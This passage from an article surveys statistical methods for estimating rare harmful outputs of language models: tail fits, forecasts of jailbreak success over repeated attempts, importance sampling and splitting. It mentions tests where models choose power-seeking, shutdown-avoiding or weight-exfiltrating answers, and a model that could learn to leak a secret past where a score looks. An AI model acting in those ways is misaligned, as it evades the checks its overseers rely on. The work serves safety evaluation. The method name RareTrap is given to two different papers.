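| Model | ξ after the transform | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.004 | −0.134 to 0.110 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.055 | −0.229 to 0.047 |
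| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.099 | −0.217 to −0.013 |
| Mistral-Nemo | −0.179 | −0.273 to −0.088 |

The first two intervals include zero, so those results can't show whether the transformed scores have a finite maximum. The other two suggest that a maximum exists but don't locate it precisely. It would lie σ/|ξ| above the threshold. For Llama-3.1-8B that distance is about 10σ, but the ends of the interval for ξ correspond to 5σ and 77σ.

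The transform also changes what an endpoint means. If the original scores thin out smoothly until they reach 1, as the Beta(2,4) scores do when divided by 100, the transformed scores have a ξ of zero, whatever ξ was before. We would therefore expect a ξ near zero if the worst responses can reach the top of the judge's scale, while a negative ξ suggests a maximum below the top. But Mistral-Nemo had already produced a response scoring 0.998, so any maximum for that model lies between 0.998 and 1. We can learn almost nothing from such a narrow range about how harmful its worst response could be.

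Even the corrected fits used only 300 scores, the top 1% of 30,000 responses, while Zhou's third condition requires 500. By the standard error formula above, distinguishing a ξ of −0.1 from zero with 80% probability takes more than 700 scores above the threshold, or over 70,000 trials if the threshold is the top 1%. Comparing two models takes more scores, and Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 in ξ with 80% probability takes at least 1,570 above the threshold for each model. If the threshold is the top 5%, that means 31,400 prompts per model, and detecting a difference of 0.05 would take about 125,600.

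The choice of threshold produced another false result. Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds. At the top 3%, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139 and their intervals didn't overlap, but the pair failed the stability condition because the estimates changed too much at neighbouring thresholds. Across a wider range of thresholds, the standard deviation of each model's ξ was between 0.11 and 0.19. An analyst who reported only the top 3% could have presented this variation as a real difference between the models.

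At the top 1%, the same pair was the only one with similar enough averages to compare. Its difference was 0.095, just under the cutoff. In simulations with a true difference of 0.10, the final two requirements were met only about 46% of the time. The study therefore doesn't show that the models' tails are the same.

Zhou also tried a different judge, scoring the responses by how improbable their words were under another language model. This measure has no upper limit, but the test still rejected the generalized Pareto fit for every model. Many of the highest scores went to computer code and website boilerplate rather than unusually bad versions of ordinary text. A single smooth tail may not describe top scores that come from different kinds of text. The same could happen with harmful outputs if some are insults and others are working instructions for a weapon.

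### Using a fitted endpoint as the maximum

*Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (Ahmadian and Torfah, 2026) still uses a fitted endpoint as the maximum, to estimate how much secret information a computer system could leak in the worst case. The software runs the system many times and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the values above a high threshold, such as the top 5%. If ξ is negative, it returns u − σ/ξ as the maximum, and otherwise it returns infinity. It keeps sampling until the estimated margin of error is below a chosen tolerance.

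They tested the software on simulated systems whose true maximum they knew. In one, an attacker gets a single guess at a password made of a word, a digit and a symbol. For the smallest dictionary, the best guess succeeds 18.5% of the time, and the estimate was 18.8%. In another, an attacker measures a chip's power use to learn about its secret key. For three chips, the true maximum leakage was 7, 12 and 22 millivolts, and the estimates were 7.2, 11.4 and 21.2. All were within the tolerance of 4 millivolts, but two of the three were too low, so the estimates alone would not have been safe upper limits.

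These results required between 17 million and 37 million samples for the password tests and 341 million for the largest chip. The simulation could generate that many in about 23 minutes, but the same number of responses from a large language model, each scored by a judge, would cost far more.

The stated confidence also depends on the tail having the assumed shape. The rule for when to stop sampling uses only the margin of error, which can be small even when the distribution fits badly. Calculating that margin involves assuming that the estimates roughly follow a bell curve in large samples. Zhou states this standard result only for ξ above −0.5, which excludes the evenly spread scores of the tank problem.

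If the maximum is known to lie below some value, the software can force ξ to be negative and keep the endpoint below that value. For Zhou's toxicity scores, this would have replaced an infinite maximum with one no higher than 1. But it would also have hidden the infinite result, which was a useful sign that the fit was wrong. Ahmadian and Torfah acknowledge that their method can miss rare events. In some comparisons with an exact checker, it approved systems that broke a rule, because violations were too rare to appear in the sample.

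An earlier dispute over image classifiers shows how such a failure can go unnoticed. Tiny changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it. A successful attack shows that a change of that size is enough, but not that every smaller change would fail. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used a score called CLEVER to try to estimate the smallest change that any attack would need.

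If a classifier scores the correct label higher than another label by g, and changing the image can reduce this lead by at most L per unit of change, then any attack that switches the classifier to the other label needs a change of at least g/L. L is the steepest slope of the lead anywhere near the image, and it has to be estimated. Weng and colleagues measured the slope at 1,024 random points around the image and kept the highest value. They repeated this 500 times, fitted a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima, and used its upper endpoint as their estimate of L.

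The distribution passed a fit test for nearly all the images. Even so, for the Inception-v3 classifier, up to 25% of the images in a test had a CLEVER score larger than the change an actual attack had needed. For the two other large classifiers, at most 4% did. In all these cases, the slope must have been steeper somewhere than the fitted maximum. The errors on Inception-v3 were fairly small, so the scores could still be useful for comparing classifiers, but they were not guaranteed lower limits.

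Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His example is a classifier that first rounds each pixel to one of a fixed set of values. As a pixel changes, its rounded value stays constant and then jumps, like a staircase. Random points nearly always land on the flat parts, where the slope is zero, so CLEVER scores the classifier as extremely robust even if it is easy to fool. Replacing each jump with a very steep ramp satisfies the method's mathematical conditions, but random points can still miss the ramps, and the user then gets a good score with no warning that it may be wrong.

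*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replied that sampling many points around the image usually avoids regions where the slope is misleadingly flat. It accepted that rounding needed separate treatment, because software can't calculate a useful slope for the staircase function that rounding produces. That treatment can help when the evaluator knows that the classifier rounds its inputs, but not when the random points miss steep regions that nobody knows about. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) agreed with Goodfellow and described CLEVER's result as only a statistical approximation of the lower limit.

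## Forecasting the worst result of many more attempts

Forecasting the worst result of the next n attempts is easier than finding an absolute maximum, because it only requires extrapolating the tail as far as n attempts are likely to reach. If n is larger than the number of trials already run, k, the forecast still requires an assumption, either about the tail or about how the chance of success varies between prompts.

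Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, make an assumption about the tail and forecast what will happen when a model receives many different prompts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes an assumption about success rates and forecasts what will happen when someone tries the same harmful requests repeatedly. Both methods count outputs that cross a danger threshold set in advance, so they forecast how likely harm becomes, not how severe it gets.

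A larger test can measure rarer behaviours, but some will still be too rare for it to measure reliably. OpenAI simulates deployment with realistic prompts to estimate how often its models misbehave, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that the simulation can't give a reliable estimate once a behaviour is rare enough.

### Extending the highest probabilities

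A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that a single try draws a harmful response. It distinguishes a refused prompt that would succeed once in a thousand tries from one that would succeed once in a billion, while an ordinary test treats the two alike. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts tends to rise in a regular way as the set grows.

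To turn this pattern into a straight line, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

s = −log(−log p)

With natural logarithms, a probability of one in a million becomes −2.6, 1% becomes −1.5, 50% becomes 0.4 and 99% becomes 4.6. The score has no upper limit, but every score converts back to a probability below 1. A forecast therefore can't go past the top of the scale, unlike the tank formula's estimates, which can.

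They then take the ten highest scores among the k tested prompts and fit the line

log(share of prompts scoring above s) = a·s + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores. One prompt in n scores above the point where the share is 1/n, so the forecast for the worst of n prompts is

s = −(log n + b) / a

In extreme value theory terms, the scores have a tail index of zero. Jones and colleagues motivate this assumption by a loose analogy with how language models improve during training, so the main evidence for it is how well the forecasts work.

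Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds the same amount to the score, which means that it multiplies the logarithm of the probability by the same fraction. Suppose the fitted line gives one in a billion for 100 prompts and one in a million for 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 9 to 6, so it keeps shrinking by a third:

| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
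| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 60 |

A test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly show no harm here, but someone who found the best prompt in a million could exploit the model quite easily. The forecast is also sensitive to the slope. Even when the tail is perfectly straight, a slope estimated from ten points is typically off by 30% or more. A 30% error would either lower the forecast for 100,000 prompts to 1 in 2,500 or raise it to 1 in 120.

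The same line gives all three of the paper's risk measures. The formula directly gives the highest elicitation probability, or worst-query risk. To estimate how often dangerous prompts occur, the evaluator picks a threshold and solves for n. In the example, about one prompt in 510,000 has an elicitation probability above 1%. Estimating aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful output, requires a simulation. It draws n elicitation probabilities at random, using the line for the rarest prompts and the test results for the rest, and combines them with the formula for independent attempts. Jones and colleagues found that aggregate risk can be high even when no single prompt is likely to succeed.

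### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues' main test covered instructions for 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts. They ran these on four Anthropic models, fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 prompts, and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared the results with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and extends the curve.

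| Forecast | Average error, straight line | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Frequency of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so an average error of 1.7 means missing by a factor of about 50. The forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten in 72% of cases. For the overall average to reach 1.7, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of thousands on average. The average error fell from 2.0 with 100 prompts to 1.3 with 1,000. The baseline barely improved, because most of the extra prompts were ordinary and carried little information about the highest probabilities.

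The line's forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Jones and colleagues treat a method as unbiased if it is too low 50% of the time, but even a perfectly drawn line would be too low 63% of the time. That is the chance that at least one of n prompts scores above a level that exactly one prompt in n exceeds. The forecasts therefore tend to be too high, which is the safer direction. An evaluator who wants a level that the highest of n prompts will stay below 95% of the time can read the line at about 20n. In the example above, this raises the figure for 10,000 prompts from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 230. This adjustment allows for luck in the later prompts but not for errors in the line.

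A more basic weakness of these results is that they count only one particular harmful sentence as success, although a model can convey the same information in many other words. Jones and colleagues chose this definition to save computing power, because they could calculate the sentence's probability exactly. They therefore also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and checking for a key term. The average error was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest probability seen in testing would remain the highest. When the highest probability was below 50% in testing but above 50% later, the forecast was also above 50% three times out of four. The errors were smaller than in the single-sentence test partly because the probabilities were much larger, which left less room for forecasts to be wrong by powers of ten.

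Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the chance of any harmful response more efficiently and used the results for similar forecasts. They report reliable predictions for unseen prompts. But the unseen set was only 2.3 times as large as the tested one, and both came from randomly splitting a pool of 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests. This made the task much easier than forecasting the worst result across a hundred times as many prompts as were tested.

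Jones and colleagues also forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be to make misaligned choices under the worst system prompt. They generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and 107 questions with two possible answers, one of which always involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or moving the model's weights elsewhere. On average, the line's forecasts of the chance of choosing that answer were off by 5 percentage points and the baseline's by 12. When no tested system prompt had pushed the chance above 50%, the errors were 14 and 18 points, so the line had a smaller advantage in the cases where a developer would most need a forecast. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions also may not match what it does in practice.

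Another experiment used the forecasts to plan red-teaming. An evaluator with a fixed budget can buy many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from one that costs 10 to 100 times as much. Across 223 such choices, the forecasts were right about which option was better 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always giving the more common answer. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. The paper gives no separate baseline for those cases, so it's unclear how much of the 79% is due to the forecasts.

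All these tests drew the later prompts from the same source as the earlier ones. None involved an attacker who changes tactics after a refusal, or users who start asking for different things. The later sets were less than a thousand times as large as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues suggest that forecasts for billions of prompts would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but nobody has checked whether the line holds that far.

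### When the top of the sample misleads

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies the sources of error in these forecasts. Some of the error is noise that differs between models only in scale. With ten points, this noise tends to make the forecast too high. The fit assumes that about one prompt in 1,000 would exceed the highest of 1,000 scores, but on a logarithmic scale the true figure averages about one in 1,800, so the line rises too fast. This probably helps explain why the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were more often too high than too low.

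The tail may also bend away from the fitted line. The forecast is too high if the scores thin out faster than the line implies, and too low if they thin out more slowly. A bend within the range of the test would show up as a poor fit, but a moderate one is easy to miss with only ten points.

The most dangerous error comes from a rare kind of prompt that the test doesn't contain. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 belongs to a kind that nearly always succeeds. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including none of them, but 90,000 later prompts would include about nine. The test's ten highest scores may lie on a perfectly straight line even when it has missed these prompts.

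Forecasts can be too low on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took user prompts labelled as toxic from the WildChat collection and measured the chance that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a line fitted to 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60 for the next 2,050 prompts, only about eight times as many.

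No forecaster can recover information that the common prompts don't contain, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and train the model so that the forecast from the test set matches the highest scores in the deployment set. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the error by a factor of 3.2.

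Training a model on a risk score can also make the score less meaningful, because the model might learn to leak the password later in its response, after the part the score covers. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer responses from a model before and after training, and found 388 leaks before and none after. The method still needs a large set of scored prompts for training, and the benefit may not extend to kinds of prompts missing from that set.

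### Repeating the same requests

Someone who wants a harmful answer doesn't need a million different requests and can keep trying one. The best-of-N success rate is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds (N in the name is n here). In 2024, John Hughes and colleagues found that this rate often follows a power law, which Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) set out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*:

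−log(success rate) ≈ C·n^(−α)

When the success rate is close to 1, the left side nearly equals the share of requests that have not yet succeeded, so that share falls by the same factor with each tenfold increase in attempts.

This is odd, because the chance that a single request keeps failing falls much faster. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is about 1 in 23,000. Schaeffer and colleagues explain the slower fall in the average by the variation in success rates across requests. After n attempts, most requests with a success rate well above 1/n have succeeded, and most of those well below it have not. So the share of requests that have not yet succeeded is roughly the share with a success rate below 1/n. If that share is proportional to (1/n)^α, the power law follows. They also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law can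 arise only if success rates are distributed this way near zero.

The explanation also accounts for an exception. Every request in the test succeeded against Meta's Llama 3 8B within the permitted number of attempts. Because no group of very hard requests slowed the average down, the success rate rose faster than any power law.

Fitting a straight line to the early part of the curve is a poor way to forecast the rest. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the points on the curve are not independent. For a single request, the number of successes in k attempts determines the estimate for every smaller number of attempts, so 100 points can all come from one observation. Ordinary regression treats them as 100 independent observations, and it sometimes predicts success rates above 100%.

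Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that success rates across requests follow a Beta distribution, one of a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and choose the curve that makes the observed numbers of successes most probable. A request with no successes in 100 attempts then counts as evidence of a low success rate, not a rate of zero. Feng and colleagues built their method, SABER, on the same Beta model a few months later.

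### From 100 attempts to 1,000

A Beta distribution has two parameters. The first, α, controls how many requests have success rates near zero, and β controls how many have rates near 1. Averaging the chance of n failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, over this distribution gives

Γ(α + β)·Γ(β + n) / [Γ(β)·Γ(α + β + n)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. If all success rates are equally likely (α = β = 1), this reduces to 1/(n + 1). For large n, it is close to C·n^(−α), with C equal to Γ(α + β)/Γ(β). The best-of-N success rate is therefore about

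1 − C·n^(−α)

Feng and colleagues get their best results by replacing C with something they can measure. If A is the share of requests that succeeded within k attempts, the forecast for n attempts is

1 − (1 − A)·(k/n)^α

Suppose 63% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.16. Making ten times as many attempts multiplies the remaining 37% by 10^(−0.16), or 0.69, which leaves about 26% unsuccessful. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is therefore 74%. Under the paper's formula, a larger α means faster growth, although the paper at one point describes a small α as the fast case.

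The paper tested the method on 159 harmful requests, using three automated attacks, two models and two judges. For each of the 12 combinations, it used 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates, then forecast the 1,000-attempt rate from 100 attempts. The 12 errors average 1.66 percentage points, although the paper's introduction gives 1.25. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, was off by 12.04 points because it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed.

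The average makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the true rate was above 97% in half of the combinations, which leaves little room for error in percentage points. In one of these, the method forecast that 3.6% of requests would remain unsuccessful, when the true figure was 1.3%. The forecasts were also too low in nine of the 12 combinations, by up to six percentage points, which in a safety test means understating the risk. The Beta distribution passed a test of fit in nine combinations, though the forecasts were still fairly accurate in the other three.

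SABER can also estimate how many attempts it takes to reach a given success rate. For a rate of 95%, its forecasts from 200 attempts were 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These numbers were close to the 200 attempts already made. When α is small, the number needed can be much larger and the estimate very uncertain. In the example with an α of 0.16, reaching 95% would take about 27 million attempts, but if α were 0.14, it would take about 160 million.

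Some requests may also never succeed, for example because a filter blocks them every time. The basic formula doesn't allow for this, since a Beta distribution gives every request some chance of success and the forecast always approaches 100%. Feng and colleagues offer an extension with a fixed share of impossible requests, so the curve levels off below 100%. But a request that has failed 100 times could have a success rate of zero or one in 100,000, and these lead to very different forecasts for a million attempts.

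A team with a fixed number of attempts can reduce the uncertainty by spreading them over more requests. In a simulation with 10,000 total attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about 10 attempts at each of 1,000 requests.

### Why rankings can reverse

An attack that works best on the first attempt can fall behind after several more. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, an attack called ADV-LLM had the higher success rate on a single attempt, but an attack from Hughes and colleagues had overtaken it by the 15th. The fitted Beta distributions reproduce the reversal, although they put it slightly earlier, at about nine attempts:

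| Attempts | ADV-LLM (α = 0.16, β = 0.44) | Hughes and colleagues' attack (α = 0.37, β = 2.14) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 15% |
| 10 | 49% | 50% |
| 100 | 65% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 90% |

ADV-LLM tends either to succeed quickly or to fail almost every time. By the fitted distribution, about 26% of requests have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt, compared with about 11% for the other attack. The other attack's success rates are mostly modest, but fewer are close to zero, and after many attempts only the requests with rates close to zero still haven't succeeded.

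Rankings of models can change for the same reason. Angell and colleagues sampled responses to 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. At first, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order had reversed by 1,000 responses per request. After 10,000, Llama had given harmful responses to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. A developer who compares models on one response per request could therefore choose the one that is easier to exploit with repeated attempts.

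### How the forecasts differ from the tank formula

The tank formula assumes that scores are spread evenly up to a maximum, so its forecast barely rises with more attempts. If the highest of 100 severity scores is 60, the estimated maximum is 60.6, and the forecast for the worst of a million attempts is also 60.6. The forecast rises much more if scores become ten times rarer with every 5 points, the kind of tail that Jones and colleagues assume for their converted scores. With that tail, if one score in 100 exceeds 60, the forecast is 65 for 1,000 attempts and 80 for a million.

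Schaeffer and colleagues used a version of the tank formula on AI test results, though not to estimate a worst case. They let the distribution of success rates end below 100%, because even the easiest request in a set may succeed only 1% or 10% of the time. According to Kazdan and colleagues, they estimated this end point as the highest observed success rate times (1 + 1/k), where k is the number of attempts per request. Kazdan and colleagues object that the formula suits evenly spread values and these success rates aren't evenly spread. They also found that including an end point didn't improve forecasts. Another problem is that the maximum is taken over requests, so the tank formula would divide by the number of requests, not the number of attempts per request. The highest success rate also has little effect on long forecasts, because they depend on the requests that are hardest to exploit.

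The three approaches would reveal their errors in different ways:

| Method | Assumption about what the test hasn't seen | Sign of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Tank formula | Scores are equally common up to the maximum | A single later score above the upper limit |
| Jones and colleagues | The highest converted scores stay on a straight line | Several later prompts score far above the line |
| Feng and colleagues | Success rates follow a Beta distribution down to zero | The success rate levels off, or keeps rising faster than forecast |

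A single prompt that exceeds the forecast is weak evidence against the straight line, since even a perfect forecast is too low 63% of the time. An evaluator can check the line before release by fitting it to 100 of 1,000 prompts and comparing it with the other 900. The equivalent check for SABER is to forecast the 100-attempt rate from the first 10 attempts. These checks can reveal a bend in the tail or a poorly fitting distribution, but not a kind of prompt that is missing from all 1,000, in which case the first sign of the error would come from users. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to track the highest elicitation probability after release, so that a developer can see it rising before a harmful response appears.

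An evaluator could also estimate severity by making a separate forecast for each of several danger thresholds, such as each level on a judge's scale from 1 to 5. Forecasts for the highest levels would be the least certain, because the fewest test prompts come close to producing the worst outputs.

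## Measuring harmful outputs too rare for plain sampling

The forecasts by Jones and colleagues start from the elicitation probabilities of individual prompts, and someone has to measure those first. The obvious way is plain sampling, which means running the same prompt k times and counting the harmful responses. If each response is harmful with a small probability p, the typical error of the estimate, as a share of p, is about

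1/√(kp)

If a model gives a harmful response to a prompt with probability p, plain sampling takes 1/p responses on average to find one, and about 100/p to estimate p with a typical error of 10% of p. When p is one in 10,000, that estimate takes about a million responses to the prompt.

If a model produces a harmful output with probability p, far fewer than 1/p samples will almost always contain no examples of it. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) had a tiny story-writing model continue the same opening 4.2 million times and still got few or no examples of the hardest-to-read text it could produce. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a count of zero can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

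Much of the later work builds on a paper by Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center. They gave random strings of text to three very small models and estimated how often a model would rank a particular word as the most likely to come next. They chose words with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and found the true rates by running about 4.3 billion inputs. They then compared methods for estimating those rates with only 65,536 runs of the model. Importance sampling was generally the most accurate, and later researchers adapted it to harmful responses.

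### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the evaluator draws responses from a second model that misbehaves more often, here called the helper, and then corrects for the difference. Let P(x) be the chance that the tested model writes response x, and Q(x) the chance that the helper does. Each harmful response counts as P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1, so the estimate from k responses is

(1/k) × the sum of P(x)/Q(x) over the harmful responses

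The evaluator can calculate both probabilities by multiplying the probabilities that each model gives to successive words. This requires access to the word probabilities, which companies often don't provide.

Suppose the tested model has only two possible harmful responses, A and B:

| Response | Tested model | Helper | Weight, P(x)/Q(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 in 100,000 | 10% | 0.0002 |
| B | 8 in 100,000 | 40% | 0.0002 |

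Of 100 responses from the helper, about 50 will be harmful. The estimate is then 50 × 0.0002 / 100, or one in 10,000, which is correct. The typical error is 10%, so 100 responses from this helper give about as precise an estimate as a million from the tested model.

The helper must be able to produce every harmful response that the tested model can. If it never writes B, the estimate settles at one in 50,000, a fifth of the true value, no matter how many samples are taken.

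A helper that writes B very rarely is almost as bad. Suppose it writes A half the time and B once in 10,000 responses. The weight of B is now 0.8. About 99% of samples of 100 responses contain no B and give an estimate of around one in 50,000. The other 1% give an estimate about 80 times too high. The average of the estimates over many samples is still correct, but the estimate from a single evaluation will almost certainly be too low. It will also look precise, because every harmful response in the sample has the same small weight.

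Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of error. As a share of the true probability, the squared error averages

[(1 − r) + D] / (kr)

Here r is the share of the helper's responses that are harmful, and D measures how unevenly the helper covers harmful responses (the variance of their weights divided by the square of their average weight). The first helper has an r of 0.5 and a D of zero. The last has almost the same r but a D of about 3,200, so with 100 responses its typical error is eight times the true probability, hardly better than ten times for plain sampling. Evaluators can estimate D from their sample, but the estimate is least reliable when coverage is worst, because the sample is missing the responses with the largest weights.

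### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to measure how often models give harmful answers to plainly harmful requests. They first compared 10,000 random answers to each of their 313 requests with a single "greedy" answer, in which the model always picks the most likely next word:

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
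|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's mistakes could account for some of the increase. A judge that wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000 would flag at least one answer as harmful for 63% of the requests, even if the model always refused. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge errs much less often than that, at least on Olmo's refusals.

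To make the helper, Angell and colleagues altered the tested model's internal activity so that it refused less often, then combined the altered version with the original. Including the original means the helper can still produce any response the original could, and it makes the weights more even. They chose the combination using a tenth of the requests and applied it to all of them. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough for probabilities near one in 10,000.

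The figure of 10 to 20 depends on rough reference values, which were estimated from 10,000 plain samples. If ten of those samples are harmful, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.05% to 0.18%. The comparison also left out requests for which none of the 10,000 samples was harmful. Importance sampling would be most useful for these requests, but nobody has checked its estimates for them, such as one of five in a trillion for Phi-4.

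Angell and colleagues used the same method to measure how much the wording of a request matters. They compared each request with 25 rewordings, which another model had written without trying to get round any safeguards. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. The highest of 25 noisy estimates will tend to be too high, but fresh samples confirmed a large effect. In a subset of 100 requests, Llama gave at least one harmful answer in 100 tries to 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the worst rewordings. An elicitation probability therefore applies only to one exact wording, and may be thousands of times too low for another.

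Their forecast for unseen rewordings uses these estimates directly. If F(τ) is the share of tested prompts with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

F is 1 above the highest tested value, so the formula assigns zero probability to anything worse. But the test covered only a random 30% of the rewordings, so there was a 70% chance that the highest value was among the untested ones. The formula therefore can't replace a method that extends the tail beyond the tested values, like the one Jones and colleagues use.

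### Larger savings

Yang and colleagues trained their helper instead of only adjusting the original model's activity, and they didn't need starting examples of the rare behaviour. They tested it on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, in two models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For the rarest events in one group, which involved particular words appearing in the output, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. In the smaller model, 128 samples typically gave an estimate within a factor of about 16 of the true probability 95% of the time. They chose these events because they could verify the true probabilities independently. It is also much easier to tell whether a response contains a certain word than whether it would help someone build a weapon.

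Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, use a method without weights. They blend the tested model, Qwen 3 4B, with a version that rarely refuses, and measure how often different blends comply with a harmful request. The logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as the tested model's share of the blend rises, so they extend the line to a share of 100%. If a blend with a 70% share complies 10% of the time and one with an 80% share complies 1% of the time, the forecast for the tested model is one in 10,000.

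The saving of up to 30 times is for an easier task than estimating a probability. Pernice and Aranguri took requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row and tried to identify which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. A method can rank requests well and still be wrong about every probability by a factor of ten. Their method also did better than importance sampling, but they drew the importance samples directly from the less safe version, without the blending Angell and colleagues used to keep the weights even. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold elsewhere.

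### Reaching a rare event in stages

Splitting estimates a rare event's probability in stages, without a helper model. The evaluator chooses a series of levels, each more extreme than the last, and estimates the chance of reaching each level from the one before. If there are four levels and each of these chances is 10%, the chance of reaching the last level is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. With 1,000 samples at each level, the typical error would be about 19% of the true value if the samples were independent. Plain sampling would need about 280,000 trials to be as accurate.

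*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, published in September 2026, applies splitting to models that outsiders can access only by sending prompts. It measures responses that run on for far too long, which wastes computing power. Its method, RareTrap, starts with 1,000 random prompts and sets the first level at the length that the longest tenth of the responses exceed. It then makes small random changes to the prompts behind those responses, and keeps a change only if the new response is still above the level. This gives a new set of 1,000 prompts, and the longest tenth of their responses sets the next level.

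Small changes to text are hard to define because replacing one word can change the whole meaning. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with this by splitting on a model's internal activity instead of its text. Its method, RareTrap, represents each prompt by 200 numbers, changes those numbers slightly, and converts them into a string of 40 words or word fragments.

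For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the levels were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens (words or parts of words), and the target was 20,000. Of the last set, 33.5% reached the target, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The final column below shows how many such responses plain sampling would have found on average with the same number of prompts:

| Model and reasoning effort | Target length | Estimated probability | Prompts used | Expected from plain sampling |
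|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 6,000 | 0.023% | 3,700 | 0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 20,000 | 0.034% | 3,700 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 20,000 | 1.3% | 1,900 | 25 |

For Claude, splitting made the difference between a usable estimate and almost no information. For GPT-5.4, plain sampling would have done nearly as well.

The study also tested ten open-weight models. With the same source of prompts, their chances of running past 20,000 tokens ranged from 0.13% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. But the results depended heavily on the source. Another Nvidia model, Nemotron Nano 9B, passed 20,000 tokens in 54.5% of cases when the prompts came from its own vocabulary and in 0.9% when they came from another model's. Few users would send prompts like these, so the study uses its figures to compare models under fixed conditions, not to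 estimate how often the behaviour occurs in normal use.

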